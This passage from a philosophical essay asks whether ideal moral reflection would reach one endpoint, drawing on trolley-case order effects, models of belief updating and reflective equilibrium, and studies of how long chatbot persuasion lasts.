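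Both calculations assume that the twelfth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is unlikely if the model has already used its best claims. The effects might then level off quickly, and later conversations would mainly remind people of what they had forgotten. People might also grow tired of hearing the same thing, or learn to spot the model's habits. But later conversations could also be more persuasive, since someone who has come to trust a model over months may check its claims less.

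The researchers list repeated conversations as a subject for future work. A suitable trial would give one group a single conversation about an issue and another group a conversation every month, then question both long after the last conversation. A third group would also talk to a model every month, but the model would switch sides each time. If people in that group ended with the views they started with, the opposing arguments would have cancelled out, and only repeated arguments for one side would produce a lasting change.

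## When shifted judgments lead to different final views

If a language model argued to someone for a housing policy one month and against it the next, the two conversations might cancel out, or she might end up leaning against the policy. The result depends on how she combines a new argument with the view she already has. Under some rules for doing this, the order of the arguments affects her final view, and under others it doesn't.

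### Updating that ignores order

Under Bayes' rule, a person revises her confidence in a claim by multiplying her odds on it by a number that measures how strongly new evidence favours it. Suppose Clara is 50 percent confident that the bystander in Switch may divert the boxcar, so her odds are 1 to 1. An argument for diverting multiplies her odds by 13/7, which makes her 65 percent confident. An equally strong argument against multiplies them by 7/13 and takes her back to 50 percent. If she hears the argument against first, she goes down to 35 percent and then back up to 50. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the order of the arguments doesn't affect her final confidence, however many she hears.

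This works even when the arguments overlap. If the second argument mostly repeats the first, it should move Clara less than it would have on its own. The same reduction would apply to the first argument if she heard it second, so the product would stay the same.

The guarantee holds only for a fixed body of evidence. If an early argument for diverting leads Clara to read more of its defenders, the order has changed what she learns, and two careful Bayesians could end up far apart. Bayes' rule also preserves differences in starting confidence. Someone who was 90 percent confident at first would be 90 percent confident again after both arguments, and only a run of evidence in one direction would bring her confidence close to Clara's.

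Moral arguments also fit the rule awkwardly. A perfect Bayesian already sees everything that follows from her beliefs, so an argument that only draws out a consequence cannot change them. Real people often learn from such arguments. The mathematics therefore shows that good updating can be unaffected by order, but not that a person who weighs moral arguments well will update this way.

### Moving part of the way towards each argument

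Now suppose that Clara places her view on a scale from 0 (diverting is wrong) to 1 (diverting is permissible). Each argument pulls her towards one end, and she always moves a fixed fraction *a* of the remaining distance. If *a* is 0.3 and she starts at 0.5, the two orders give:

- argument for, then argument against: 0.5 → 0.65 → 0.455
- argument against, then argument for: 0.5 → 0.35 → 0.545

Her first step is the same as the Bayesian's, but she does not return to 0.5, because the later argument has its full effect and also shrinks the effect of the earlier one. The argument for diverting adds *a* to her final view if it comes last, but only *a*(1 − *a*) if it comes first. The order therefore changes her final view by *a*², or 0.09 here, wherever she starts.

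Hearing the arguments repeatedly widens the gap. Each pair of arguments multiplies the influence of her starting view by (1 − *a*)², or 0.49, so less than 3 percent of it is left after five pairs. But after many pairs, her view is 0.412 if the argument against always comes last and 0.588 if the argument for does, so the gap has nearly doubled, to 0.176.

These figures describe Clara's view at the end of each pair. Between the two arguments, she swings to the other value, so in both orders she alternates between 0.412 and 0.588 for ever and never reaches a final view. The two versions of Clara follow the same cycle, out of step with each other. A commenter on a 2013 forum post, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, similarly suggested that a person might have several equilibria depending on the order of the arguments, or none, because her conclusions keep changing as she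 revisits arguments.

Clara can remove the gap by giving every argument the same weight. She moves halfway towards the first argument, a third of the way towards the second, a quarter of the way towards the third, and so on. If the argument for comes first, she goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and back to 0.5. If the argument against comes first, she goes to 0.25 and back to 0.5. Her view is then the average of her starting view and all the arguments so far, which does not depend on their order. But she has to remember roughly how many arguments she has heard, and by the hundredth she should move only about 1 percent of the way.

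Moving a fixed fraction of the way is a simple case of the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In their model, a person takes her current belief as an anchor and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence. In one version, favourable evidence raises the belief by a fraction of the distance to the top of the scale, and unfavourable evidence lowers it by a fraction of the distance to the bottom. Clara's calculation is the case where every argument has full strength and the two fractions are equal.

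Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts that the latest evidence will count most when people hear mixed evidence and state their belief after each item. If people answer only once, after a few simple items, it predicts that the first item will count most, because they anchor on it and adjust for the rest together. Early evidence should also count more in a long series, because people become less responsive as they go on. So, on this model, whether the first or the last argument has more influence depends partly on how often people are asked for an answer.

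### Fitting later verdicts to the first one

The belief-adjustment model describes one belief and several pieces of evidence about it. In the trolley experiments, people gave verdicts on two different cases, and the first verdict influenced the second. In a simple description, a person keeps her first verdict and moves her next verdict part of the way towards it.

The ratings that Schwitzgebel and Cushman collected in 2015 give a rough idea of how far people move their rating of one case toward their rating of the case before it. People rated Switch 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2, which is worse, when they read it after Push or Drop. Push and Drop averaged 5.5 and 4.8 when read first, with a midpoint of 5.15, so Switch moved 1.0 point out of a possible 1.95, or about half the way. After Switch, Push moved from 5.5 to 5.2, about 13 percent of the way, and Drop moved from 4.8 to 4.3, about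 31 percent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman do not report these fractions, which are rough calculations from group averages. The averages cannot show whether everyone moved half the way or some people repeated their first score while others ignored it.

In the Göttingen series, the same calculation gives a shift of about 73 percent for Switch when it came last in a chain of cases that began with Push. This fits the suggestion that a chain of similar cases shifts a verdict more than a single comparison does, although that experiment was small.

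We can also use the fractions to work out what would happen if Clara kept thinking. Suppose that her fresh reaction is 3.2 to Switch and 5.5 to Push, that her rating of Switch moves half of the way towards her rating of Push, and that her rating of Push moves 13 percent of the way towards her rating of Switch. Her final ratings depend on what she does with her earlier verdicts.

| What Clara does with earlier verdicts | Final view if she read Switch first | Final view if she read Push first |
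|---|---|---|
| Never reopens them | Switch 3.2, Push 5.2 | Switch 4.4, Push 5.5 |
| Judges both cases again and again, each time adjusting from her fresh reaction | Switch 4.3, Push 5.3 | Switch 4.3, Push 5.3 |
| Judges both cases again and again, each time adjusting from her latest verdict | Both 5.0 | Both 5.2 |

If Clara never reconsiders a verdict, the order effect is permanent. If she goes back to each case and can still recall her reaction to it on its own, the two orders lead to the same view, and almost all of the difference disappears the first time she reconsiders. If each new verdict replaces her original reaction, she ends up thinking that the two cases are equally bad, but how bad she thinks they are depends slightly on which she read first.

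The first row mostly reproduces the data, while the other two extrapolate from them because the questionnaire asked for each verdict only once. Asking people who read Switch first to rate it again after Push would show which row is closest to what people do. Their average would rise towards 4.3 if they adjust from a fresh reaction, or stay near 3.2 if they do not reconsider their first rating.

### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

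Clara may also look for a principle that fits her verdicts, and then change the verdicts that conflict with it. Philosophers usually describe this process, called reflective equilibrium, with metaphors of balance and fit. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a procedure that a computer can carry out.

The procedure starts from a fixed list of sentences about a topic and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts or denies. They may conflict with one another, as long as she doesn't accept and deny the same sentence. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the list, which serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. The procedure then scores each combination of commitments and theory in three ways, where *N* is the number of sentences on the list:

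- Account is how well the theory matches the commitments. It equals 1 − (mismatches / *N*)². A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply counts as one mismatch, and an implication that the person has not accepted counts as 0.3.
- Systematicity is how much the theory covers with few principles. It equals 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of implied sentences)², so a theory with one principle scores 1.
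- Faithfulness is how far the person has stayed with her starting commitments. It equals 1 − (starting commitments dropped or denied / *N*)².

The overall score, which Beisbart and colleagues call the achievement function, is a weighted sum of account, systematicity and faithfulness. The weights add up to 1, and in their examples they are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. The computer first finds the theory that scores highest with the person's current commitments, then the commitments that score highest with that theory. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. The score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, so the process always stops.

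Suppose that Clara's list has four sentences:

1. A surgeon must not kill one patient to save five with his organs.
2. The bystander may divert the boxcar in Switch.
3. The bystander must not push the hiker in Push.
4. One must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

The fourth sentence implies the first and the third and contradicts the second. If Clara read Switch first, she accepts the first three. Under the formulas above, the computer selects the fourth as her theory, because one principle covers so much, and then changes her verdict on the second to a denial. This final view scores 0.994. Keeping her verdict on Switch as an unexplained exception would score 0.978, and replacing the general principle with her three verdicts as separate principles would score 0.863. If Clara read Push first, she already denies the second sentence and arrives at the same view, so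 reflection removes the order effect in this example.

We can now add a fifth sentence, a strict version of the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which says that killing one person to save five is permissible if the death is a side effect and wrong if it is the means. The Doctrine implies the first three sentences. The Clara who read Switch first adopts the Doctrine, and the Clara who read Push first adopts the ban on killing. Both end with the highest possible score of 1, so the procedure gives neither a reason to change her view. Order changed only one verdict, but the difference became permanent because a neat principle was available for each version of that verdict.

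The same initial judgments can lead to different final views. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, a person accepts five sentences that are consistent but unrelated. Two incompatible principles each cover some of them, and by symmetry they do equally well. The computer simulation chooses at random between equally good steps, and its choice determines the person's final view.

The procedure does not always find a highest-scoring combination of theory and commitments, because each step changes only one of the two. It found one in 95 percent of 500 runs from random starting commitments, and in 88 percent of runs when the researchers varied the weights instead.

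### Simulations from different starting points

Researchers on the same project later tested whether different starting commitments lead to the same final ones. They generated 13,000 artificial topics, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments linking them. For each topic, they drew two random sets of starting commitments and ran the procedure from both. They gave account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10.

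The comparison covers only runs that ended in a full equilibrium, where no other combination of commitments and theory scores higher and the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. About 52 percent of the 26,000 starting sets led to at least one full equilibrium. Of those, 77 percent led to only one, so chance decisions between equally good steps affected the result for the other 23 percent. In 2,444 pairs, both starting sets led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 27 percent of these pairs it was the same one.

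Under a looser measure of agreement, two views are compatible if a person could hold both without contradiction. About 7 percent of the pairs were compatible at the start and 31 percent at the end. Part of this gain comes from each simulated person removing contradictions from her own view. Random starting commitments often contain hidden contradictions, which make a set incompatible with every other set, while the final views contain none. Similarity, which counts the sentences two people treat alike, rose only slightly.

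In a further test, the researchers tried every possible set of starting commitments on 30 topics, 2,186 sets for each topic. In a typical topic, 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, and those 870 ended in only 22 different final views. The procedure therefore rules out most overall views. But it left every sentence open in all 30 topics, because some final view affirmed it and another denied it.

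That test included every strange combination of beliefs, while case order would change perhaps one or two of a person's verdicts. Pairs that started more alike also tended to finish more alike, which suggests that a small shift usually has a limited effect on the final view. But a small shift can still have a large effect if it changes a verdict that decides between two principles, as Clara's verdict on Switch does.

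The results also depend on choices that nobody has a principled way to make. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compares four versions of the procedure over a wide range of settings. It draws no general conclusion about how well they perform, because their behaviour depended so much on details such as the number of sentences and the weights.

*The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, an appendix to their report, proves a result that bears directly on lasting shifts. All three measures in the original procedure use squares, so a second mismatch, for example, lowers the score more than the first. In linear versions, every mismatch lowers it by the same amount. In these versions, if faithfulness has more weight than account, the best-scoring commitments always stay as close as possible to the starting ones. If account has more weight, every best-scoring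 combination is a full equilibrium.

Clara's list of four sentences has the same boundary, even with the original formulas. If we swap the weights of account and faithfulness, giving account 0.10 and faithfulness 0.35, the Clara who read Switch first still adopts the ban on killing but keeps Switch as an exception. The Clara who read Push first adopts the ban without the exception, so the two permanently disagree about Switch.

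### Considering cases one at a time

In Beisbart and colleagues' procedure, all sentences are available from the start, in no particular order. The order in which someone considered the cases beforehand can therefore affect the result only by changing their starting commitments. People more often meet cases one after another and adjust their views as they go.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated people who reason this way. They describe a case as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the victim's death is a means or whether the agent touches the victim. A rule consists of a central example and a tolerance, which is the share of features in which another case may differ and still fall under the rule. For some cases, the person has an intuition to accept or reject the case. When that intuition conflicts with her rule, she can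 drop the intuition, choose a new central example, change the tolerance, or put the case off until later. Once she has accepted or rejected a case, she never reconsiders it, and any later change to her rule must be consistent with that decision.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the process with groups of ten and counted how many different final views each group reached. When the ten started with different rules, they usually ended with close to ten different views. Starting with the same rule helped, but the groups still split, and they split more when more of the cases came with shared intuitions. Each conflict between an intuition and the rule requires a choice, and different choices lead to different rules that constrain every later choice. The groups reached few final views only if their members also resolved conflicts in the same way, gave the features the same relative importance and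 considered the cases in the same order. Different orders made them split further.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter deliberately made it easy for each simulated person to reach an equilibrium, and they argue that real people, who face more complications, should find it harder to agree. That inference is doubtful for one of their simplifications, the rule that people can't reconsider earlier cases. The rule ensures that each person finishes, but it also makes early verdicts permanent. In the calculation with Switch and Push, the two orders led to the same result because Clara could return to her first verdict. If people could reopen cases, they might take longer to settle, or might never settle, but they could also agree more. Baumgaertner and Lassiter recognise this kind of trade-off between guaranteeing that each person reaches an equilibrium and helping different people reach the same one.

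Their simulated people also never talk to each other. The researchers expect that exchanging rules and verdicts would bring people's views together faster, but they leave this to future work. Conversation could also spread the effects of an unusual case order through the whole group, if everyone listens to one person who happened to meet the cases in that order.

### When early shifts wash out and when they last

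The calculations and simulations suggest several conditions that determine whether an early shift in judgment leads to a different final view. Researchers have measured some of these conditions in people, though rarely with moral judgments.

| What matters | The shift washes out if | The shift lasts if | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts | The person reopens them and returns to the case itself | She keeps them and fits later verdicts to them | People mostly keep a moral choice after reading reasons against it, but the order experiments did not ask for a verdict again |
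| New arguments | Each gets the same weight | Each moves her a fixed fraction of the way | Order effects are well known for other beliefs, but the moral experiments did not give the same opposing arguments in both orders |
| Available principles | One principle fits best from every starting point | A simple principle fits each version of the shifted verdict | Philosophers divide over the Doctrine, whichever trolley case they read first |
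| Attachment to starting verdicts | Fit with a principle matters more | Staying faithful matters more | No measurement of the weights in people |
| Timing | The shift fades before she builds on it | She adopts a principle while the shift is fresh | Fading measured for political attitudes, with mixed results on principles |

The evidence in the first row, from Stanley and colleagues' participants, looks like lock-in, but we can infer little from it about a reflective person. Participants read the reasons a few minutes after choosing, and those who saw no new consideration among them had no cause to change their minds. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong retested participants after a week, the participants often changed their ratings, but mostly without having reconsidered the case. A verdict that drifts at random will not preserve an early shift or settle on a considered view.

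The weights are hard to measure because people do not consciously assign them. Researchers could ask a person to state a principle, show her that one of her verdicts contradicts it, and record which one she gives up. Repeating this with many principles would give an estimate of how she weighs fit against faithfulness. Horne, Powell and Hummel's Transplant experiment tested part of this. People became less confident in a principle after judging a case that conflicts with it, but they had no chance to change the verdict instead.

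An early shift in judgment can fade before it affects a person's final view, if nothing else preserves it. In the political trials, conversations with a model kept about 14 percent of their immediate effect after ten months. If an order effect faded at the same rate, the one-point shift on Switch would shrink to about 0.14 points, too little to change most people's verdicts. Nobody has followed an order effect for that long, and it might disappear much sooner, since people who read Push just before Switch have no new information or argument to remember.

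An order effect could persist after its cause has gone if it led someone to adopt a principle. If Clara condemned Switch because she had just read Push, and then adopted a ban on killing to make sense of both verdicts, she would condemn Switch again next year because of the ban. The shift would have to influence her choice of principle before it faded. In the 2012 experiment on philosophers, order seemed to influence the choice of principle, but the 2015 experiment did not replicate this result.

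## Whether ideal reflection has a single endpoint

Someone who adopts a principle while an order effect is fresh could permanently hold a different moral view than if they had seen the cases in another order. How much that would matter depends on the theory of ideal reflection. Some theories require all ideal judges to agree, others require only that each person would settle on one view, and a few allow several results.

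### What each theory requires

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if every possible ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine all of them at once, has no personal stake, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. If one ideal observer would approve of diverting the boxcar and another would condemn it, diverting it is neither right nor wrong. The traits Firth lists remove the usual sources of disagreement, such as ignorance and self-interest, but he does not mention the order in which the observer learned the facts. Perhaps an observer who has always known everything never learned the facts in any order, though it is hard to see how such a being could be otherwise normal.

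In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He allows "we" to mean only the speaker and people like her, so two groups that would value different things can each have their own values. But the definition gives no clear answer about a person who would value a thing if she learned the facts in one order but not if she learned them in another.

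Smith (1989), in the same symposium, offers a similar theory of rightness and suggests that such a theory could be derived from a theory of value. In a 1994 book, Smith argued that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. He added that all fully rational people would want the same for anyone in her circumstances. If they would not, there are no moral reasons as he understands them.

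Richard Brandt's theory, published in 1979, starts from an individual's desires. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that, for Brandt, a thing is good if a person would desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly and vividly pictures every available piece of information that would affect her desires. Suppose Clara avoids all dogs because one bit her as a child. If her aversion would disappear once she had dwelt on how rarely dogs bite, it is not rational. Brandt can accept that two people would finish with different desires, but he needs a definite answer to whether each of Clara's desires would survive this process.

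Peter Railton asks what a fully informed Clara would want the real Clara to want, rather than what the informed Clara would want for herself. The informed Clara might want to spend her days on advanced mathematics that the real Clara cannot follow, which tells us little about what is good for the real Clara. Railton's account also requires the informed Clara to give one answer.

Rawls does not need reflection to have a single endpoint, since he used reflective equilibrium mainly as a method of justification and accepted that a person might have more than one equilibrium. If she does, each resulting view is justified for her, and the method gives her no basis for preferring one.

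Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, designed his theory to cope with disagreement. In 2004 he proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and should act only where those wishes agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. The AI should hold back where the possible results of the extrapolation differ widely, which he called a large "spread". The proposal can therefore work without a settled answer about Switch, as long as people's wishes agree on enough other questions to guide the AI. But holding back is also a choice, and in a case like Switch it means that four more people die.

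Firth's and Smith's views would face a problem if different people had different endpoints, even if each person had exactly one. Order effects suggest that a single person might have several, which raises a problem for Brandt's and Lewis's views too.

### Whether the order of learning matters to an ideal judge

Well before most of the experiments on case order, philosophers doubted that full information would produce a single result. Velleman objected that people always take in facts through words, numbers, pictures or stories, and that the same fact can move a person differently in each form. Brandt asks for vivid representations but does not say which ones. Loeb (1995) also criticised Brandt for this omission and concluded that philosophers should abandon theories of this kind. The disease problem, in which people choose differently when the same numbers describe lives saved or lives lost,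 illustrates the objection. Even if Clara looked at every fact in every form, she would have to do so in some order.

In 1994, David Sobel turned this into a dilemma for theories on which a person's good depends on how her fully informed self would rank the lives open to her. According to *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the writer Gwern that reconstructs the argument, Sobel holds that some experiences give information that nobody can get any other way. The fully informed self must therefore live each life, either remembering the earlier ones or forgetting them.

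If she remembers her earlier lives, they affect how she experiences the later ones. Someone who has already lived as a film star and an explorer cannot experience a quiet village life as a lifelong villager does, so her view of it will depend on whether she lived it first or last. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she judges every life from a different standpoint, and the judgments may conflict. She then needs a way to combine them, which full information does not provide.

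Gwern replies that Sobel assumes the ideal judge must never make a mistake. Without this assumption, a judge who sometimes contradicts herself can still be a good guide, just as ordinary people compare holidays and careers without perfect accuracy. The philosopher Stephen Campbell suggests that the judge could compare lives in pairs and use a points system to settle ties. A reader of Gwern's post adds that a theory of well-being need not rank every pair of lives. If some of Clara's informed selves would recommend one life and others another, the two lives may be incomparable.

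A judge can be mistaken only if there is something to be mistaken about. David Enoch made this point in 2005 with the example of a watch. We make sure that its battery is charged because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Similarly, if the judge's verdict *makes* a life good, the verdict cannot be mistaken, so someone who holds this view has to explain which of two conflicting verdicts counts.

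Connie Rosati doubted that the ideal judge could exist. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) starts from choices that would turn us into different people, such as the choice between a religious and a secular life. Norlin (1995), in a review, illustrates her argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain kind of person can fully appreciate each life. To appreciate both, a judge would have to change her character so completely that nothing of her would be left to prefer one. Even if such a judge existed, Rosati argues, her advice might mean nothing to the person she advised. For example, if I lack empathy, I may not care what an empathetic version of me wants.

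Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that the ideal judge is very hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments apply to theories on which the judge knows all there is to know. If full information means everything the person is capable of knowing, the judge can remain recognisably the same person. Murphy (1999) notes that a more modest requirement might escape the objections. Others have tried to keep the stronger requirement. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. The unempathetic person may wish she were kinder, and would then have a reason to listen to her kinder self.

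Limiting the information makes the judge easier to imagine, but it makes the order of learning matter more. If Clara can learn only a small part of what there is to know, what she learns first will affect what she looks for next. The two Claras may then end up knowing different facts, and disagree even if each draws the right conclusion from what she knows.

### Carlsmith's case against a privileged idealization

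Sobel and Rosati doubted that one particular kind of idealization could work. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a view that had attracted him, on which a thing is valuable for a person because of the attitudes she would have after some ideal process. He argued that many kinds of idealization are available and that none is privileged over the others.

Carlsmith compares people with an imaginary robot that has the goal "maximize paperclips" in a special slot in its program. We could give the robot more knowledge and intelligence, then check that the goal was still in the slot. Human beings have no such slot, only conflicting desires, principles and habits that idealization is supposed to turn into a coherent set of values. So we cannot choose an idealization process by checking that it leaves a person's values unchanged, because on this view her values are whatever the process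 produces.

Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or logical mistakes would turn Clara from an altruist into an egoist. Before reading it, she would say that it brainwashes people, but afterwards she would say that it had shown her a better way to live. Egoism is right for her if ideal reflection includes reading the novel, but altruism may be right for her if it doesn't.

Requiring full information would specify the process without consulting Clara, but only partly, because facts alone do not determine how much weight she should give a simple principle when it conflicts with an intuition. A being who could take in every fact would also be very unlike her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light instead of happy puppies and cannot explain why to the real Carlsmith. He wonders whether this being has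 seen something precious or gone wrong, and whether that question has an answer.

If we instead choose the process using Clara's present attitudes, she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about Switch. It is also unclear why her opinions about methods should take priority over her opinions about cases, since she might reasonably reject a method because it required her to give up something she cherishes. Using her *ideal* attitudes is circular, because we first need to know which process makes her attitudes ideal. We could require that she approve of the process after going through it, but successful brainwashing would also meet that requirement.

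There is also no obvious point at which to stop improving the process. If ten copies of Clara thinking for a thousand years would judge well, a hundred copies thinking for a million years might judge better.

Carlsmith's argument shows that there are many processes to choose from, but not that they lead to different views, and he allows that they might all converge. Even if they do not, he expects nearly all his idealized selves to agree that he should not devote his life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake. Still, he thinks that learning the same things in a different order might lead a person to very different values. He also thinks that each person has to choose how far to defer to any of her hypothetical selves.

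Some people would say that she should act as if good ways of reflecting all lead to one view, because if they do, she loses by ignoring them, and if they don't, it doesn't matter which she follows. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this reasoning suits only people whose values are still vague. Someone with firm convictions could lose something she cares about by deferring to a process whose result is partly arbitrary.

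### An argument from the experiments

The experiments on case order and persuasion offer a way to test whether convergence is likely. They suggest the following argument:

- People's considered verdicts depend partly on things that give no reason for them, such as which case they read first.
- Some of this dependence would survive the improvements that ideal reflection adds.
- Some of the shifts that survive would change the view on which the person finally settles.
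- Nothing in the idea of ideal reflection picks out one order of cases and arguments as the right one.

If all of this is true of the same shifts, the same person could reflect ideally and end up with different moral views. It would not be enough for some shifts to have no reason behind them and for others to last.

### Do verdicts depend on things that are not reasons?

This claim has the best support, since case order changes verdicts on Switch even among philosophers. One objection is that many verdicts barely change. People condemned pushing the hiker whichever order they saw the cases in, and Demaree-Cotton estimated that about 80 percent of verdicts in the studies she reviewed would have been the same in either order.

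The argument doesn't need every verdict to change, though, and her estimate covers only one influence at a time. Outside the laboratory, the order of cases, the wording and the listener's part in the story may all affect the same verdict. If three influences each had an independent 20 percent chance of deciding it, the chance that none did would be about 51 percent. Demaree-Cotton discusses this possibility and says she knows of no work on how several frames interact. The influences might overlap, so that a person who resists one tends to resist them all.

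Knobe raises a more interesting objection. He thinks a framing effect may reveal several stable intuitions that contradict one another. He says he feels drawn to both answers to the disease problem at once, and is also convinced that the right answer cannot depend on the wording. In a discussion below his post, he says the key question is whether a frame temporarily prevents people from seeing the case the other way, or whether they can have the conflicting intuitions at the same time.

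If they can, the order of the cases may not matter in the end. Each Clara could bring to mind the same two intuitions, that the bystander may divert the boxcar and that he may not, and the same conviction that the order of reading is irrelevant. They could still reach different views if nothing determined which intuition to give up, but the difference would then come from the conflict between the intuitions.

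Arguments differ from case order because a good argument is a reason. If Clara changes her mind about Switch because someone has shown her a relevant difference between killing and letting die, the change is not arbitrary. But the accident that she heard this argument without the reply, or before it, is not a reason for her new judgment.

### Would the dependence survive better reflection?

A person reflecting ideally would know about order effects, compare her verdicts with each other, and return to any that looked doubtful. This involves far more than waiting fifteen seconds during a questionnaire, and more than being familiar with the cases, which did not protect philosophers from order effects.

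Knowing about order effects would help Clara estimate how likely it is that her verdict depends on the order, which, as Demaree-Cotton points out about framing effects, differs between answers. In Lanteri and colleagues' experiment, 94 percent of people accepted diverting the trolley when they judged Switch first, and 78 percent did when they judged it after the footbridge case. Suppose that nobody moved against the trend. Then of every 100 people who judged the footbridge case first, 22 rejected diverting the trolley, and 6 of those 22 would also have rejected it in the other order. If Clara is one of the 22, there is about a 73 percent chance that she would have accepted it had she read the cases the other way round. If she read Switch first and accepted diverting, the chance that her verdict depended on the order is about 17 percent. If she read Switch first and rejected diverting, the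 chance is zero.

Clara could use these figures to decide which verdicts to reopen, but not how to judge the case the second time, because reading Push first may have distorted her view of Switch or may have helped her notice something. If she adopts the answer most people give when they read Switch first, she favors that order without a reason.

In the case of arguments, the obvious improvement is to hear both sides, which Lyu and colleagues' participants did not do.

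Some dependence would probably remain after an afternoon's careful thought. We have no direct evidence about whether any would remain after reflection with unlimited time and information, and we may never get it. The best available test would be to see whether the effect shrinks steadily as people receive more of what ideal reflection includes: a chance to revise, the opposing arguments, a warning about order, and weeks to think. If it shrank a little with each addition, we could expect it to be small at the limit. The 2015 experiment tested only one such addition, the instruction to reflect, and found no shrinkage.

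### Would the shifts reach the final view?

Most persuasion fades, and an order effect may fade even sooner. Fading has different implications for different shifts in judgment, although it appears to support a single endpoint.

If Clara's condemnation of Switch came from a feeling left over from Push, the feeling will pass and ideal reflection will be free of it. If a fact or an argument changed her mind, her view may drift back only because she has forgotten what persuaded her. An ideal Clara would remember it, and the change would last unless she found a good reply. So if we judge by how quickly persuasion fades in ordinary people, we may underestimate how much of it would survive in an ideal reasoner. But an ideal Clara would also remember the arguments on the other side, which might cancel the change.

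How an ideal reasoner combines arguments determines whether their order affects her conclusion. If ideal moral reasoning has to be Bayesian, the order of a fixed set of arguments cannot matter. But few defenders of ideal reflection have claimed that it must be Bayesian, and reflective equilibrium, which many of them favour, does not work this way.

Disagreement may also shrink as people hear more arguments. Philosophers have argued about the Doctrine of the Double Effect for decades without reaching agreement. But they began with different convictions, so their disagreement is poor evidence that any one of them could have ended up on either side.

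The clearest way a temporary shift in judgment could lead to a different final view is still that the person adopts a principle before the shift fades. The 2012 result on the Doctrine of Double Effect did not replicate, so there is no demonstrated example of this step, where evidence matters most to the argument.

### Does anything single out one order?

Even if some shifts do reach the final view, a defender of a single endpoint could say that an ideal judge would consider the cases and arguments in every possible order and average the results. An ideal judge would have time to do this even for ten of them, which have 3,628,800 possible orders.

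Switch scored 3.2 when people read it first and 4.2 when they read it after a harsher case. Switch and Push have only two possible orders, so the average is 3.7, slightly on the approving side of the scale's midpoint of 4. Averaging removes the influence of order, but the verdict then depends on which other cases someone puts on the list. Suppose, for simplicity, that Switch scores 4.2 whenever at least one harsh case comes before it. With two harsh cases on the list, Switch comes first in only a third of the orders, and the average is about 3.9. With four, the average is exactly 4, and with five it is 4.03, so the verdict becomes mild disapproval.

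Averaging also works badly for principles. Suppose the possible orders lead Clara to three different views about Loop, where the track curves back and the one person's body stops the trolley. Each view answers three questions: whether it is permissible to cause a death as a side effect of saving five, whether the death in Loop is a side effect, and whether redirecting the trolley in Loop is permissible.

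| Share of orders | Causing a death as a side effect is permissible | The death in Loop is a side effect | Redirecting in Loop is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
| One third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three views is consistent, but the majority's answers are not, since the first two imply that redirecting is permissible and the majority denies this. The judge would have to give up one of the majority's answers, and voting doesn't determine which.

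She could instead start with the verdicts she holds most firmly and fit the others to them. This is sensible in many areas, and Wright's study suggests that order affects firm verdicts less. In the trolley cases, however, she would have to fit her verdict on Switch to her verdict on Push, which only someone who trusts the strong reaction to Push would accept. The rule therefore favours one of the moral views she was supposed to choose between by reflecting.

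A realist has a better answer, because she can prefer the order that most reliably leads people to the truth. She may not know which order that is, but on her view there is a truth for it to lead to. This answer isn't available if the endpoint determines what is right, as Enoch's watch example shows. So the claim that nothing singles out one order is strongest against the theories that depend most on there being a single endpoint.

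### Different evidence for different steps

Order effects and opposing arguments support different parts of the case for ideal reflection having several endpoints. The order in which Clara reads Switch and Push gives her no reason for a verdict, and it is hard to see why ideal reflection should prefer one order to the other. But there is no evidence that a shift in judgment caused by order lasts even a day, or that it would remain if she reconsidered the case.

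The shifts that Lyu and colleagues produced with chatbots lasted for two weeks, and people in both groups could defend their new verdicts with reasons. Both features would help a shift survive reflection. But the chatbots used arguments, which are reasons, so these shifts are only partly arbitrary, and hearing the other side might undo them. Nobody has shown that a single shift is both as arbitrary as the effect of case order and as durable as the chatbots' influence, so combining the two findings would overstate the argument against a single endpoint.

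Researchers could look for such a shift by having each of Lyu and colleagues' groups also talk to the other group's chatbot, then letting everyone revise their answers. If the groups still judged new dilemmas differently months later, order alone would have caused the difference, and it would have survived at least some reflection. If they agreed, something else would have to leave the endpoint open, such as a conflict between principles that fit a person's verdicts equally well.

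### How much might remain open

Ideal reflection could leave unsettled a person's judgments on a few hard cases, how much weight she gives to competing principles, or her whole moral outlook. These possibilities would have very different consequences.

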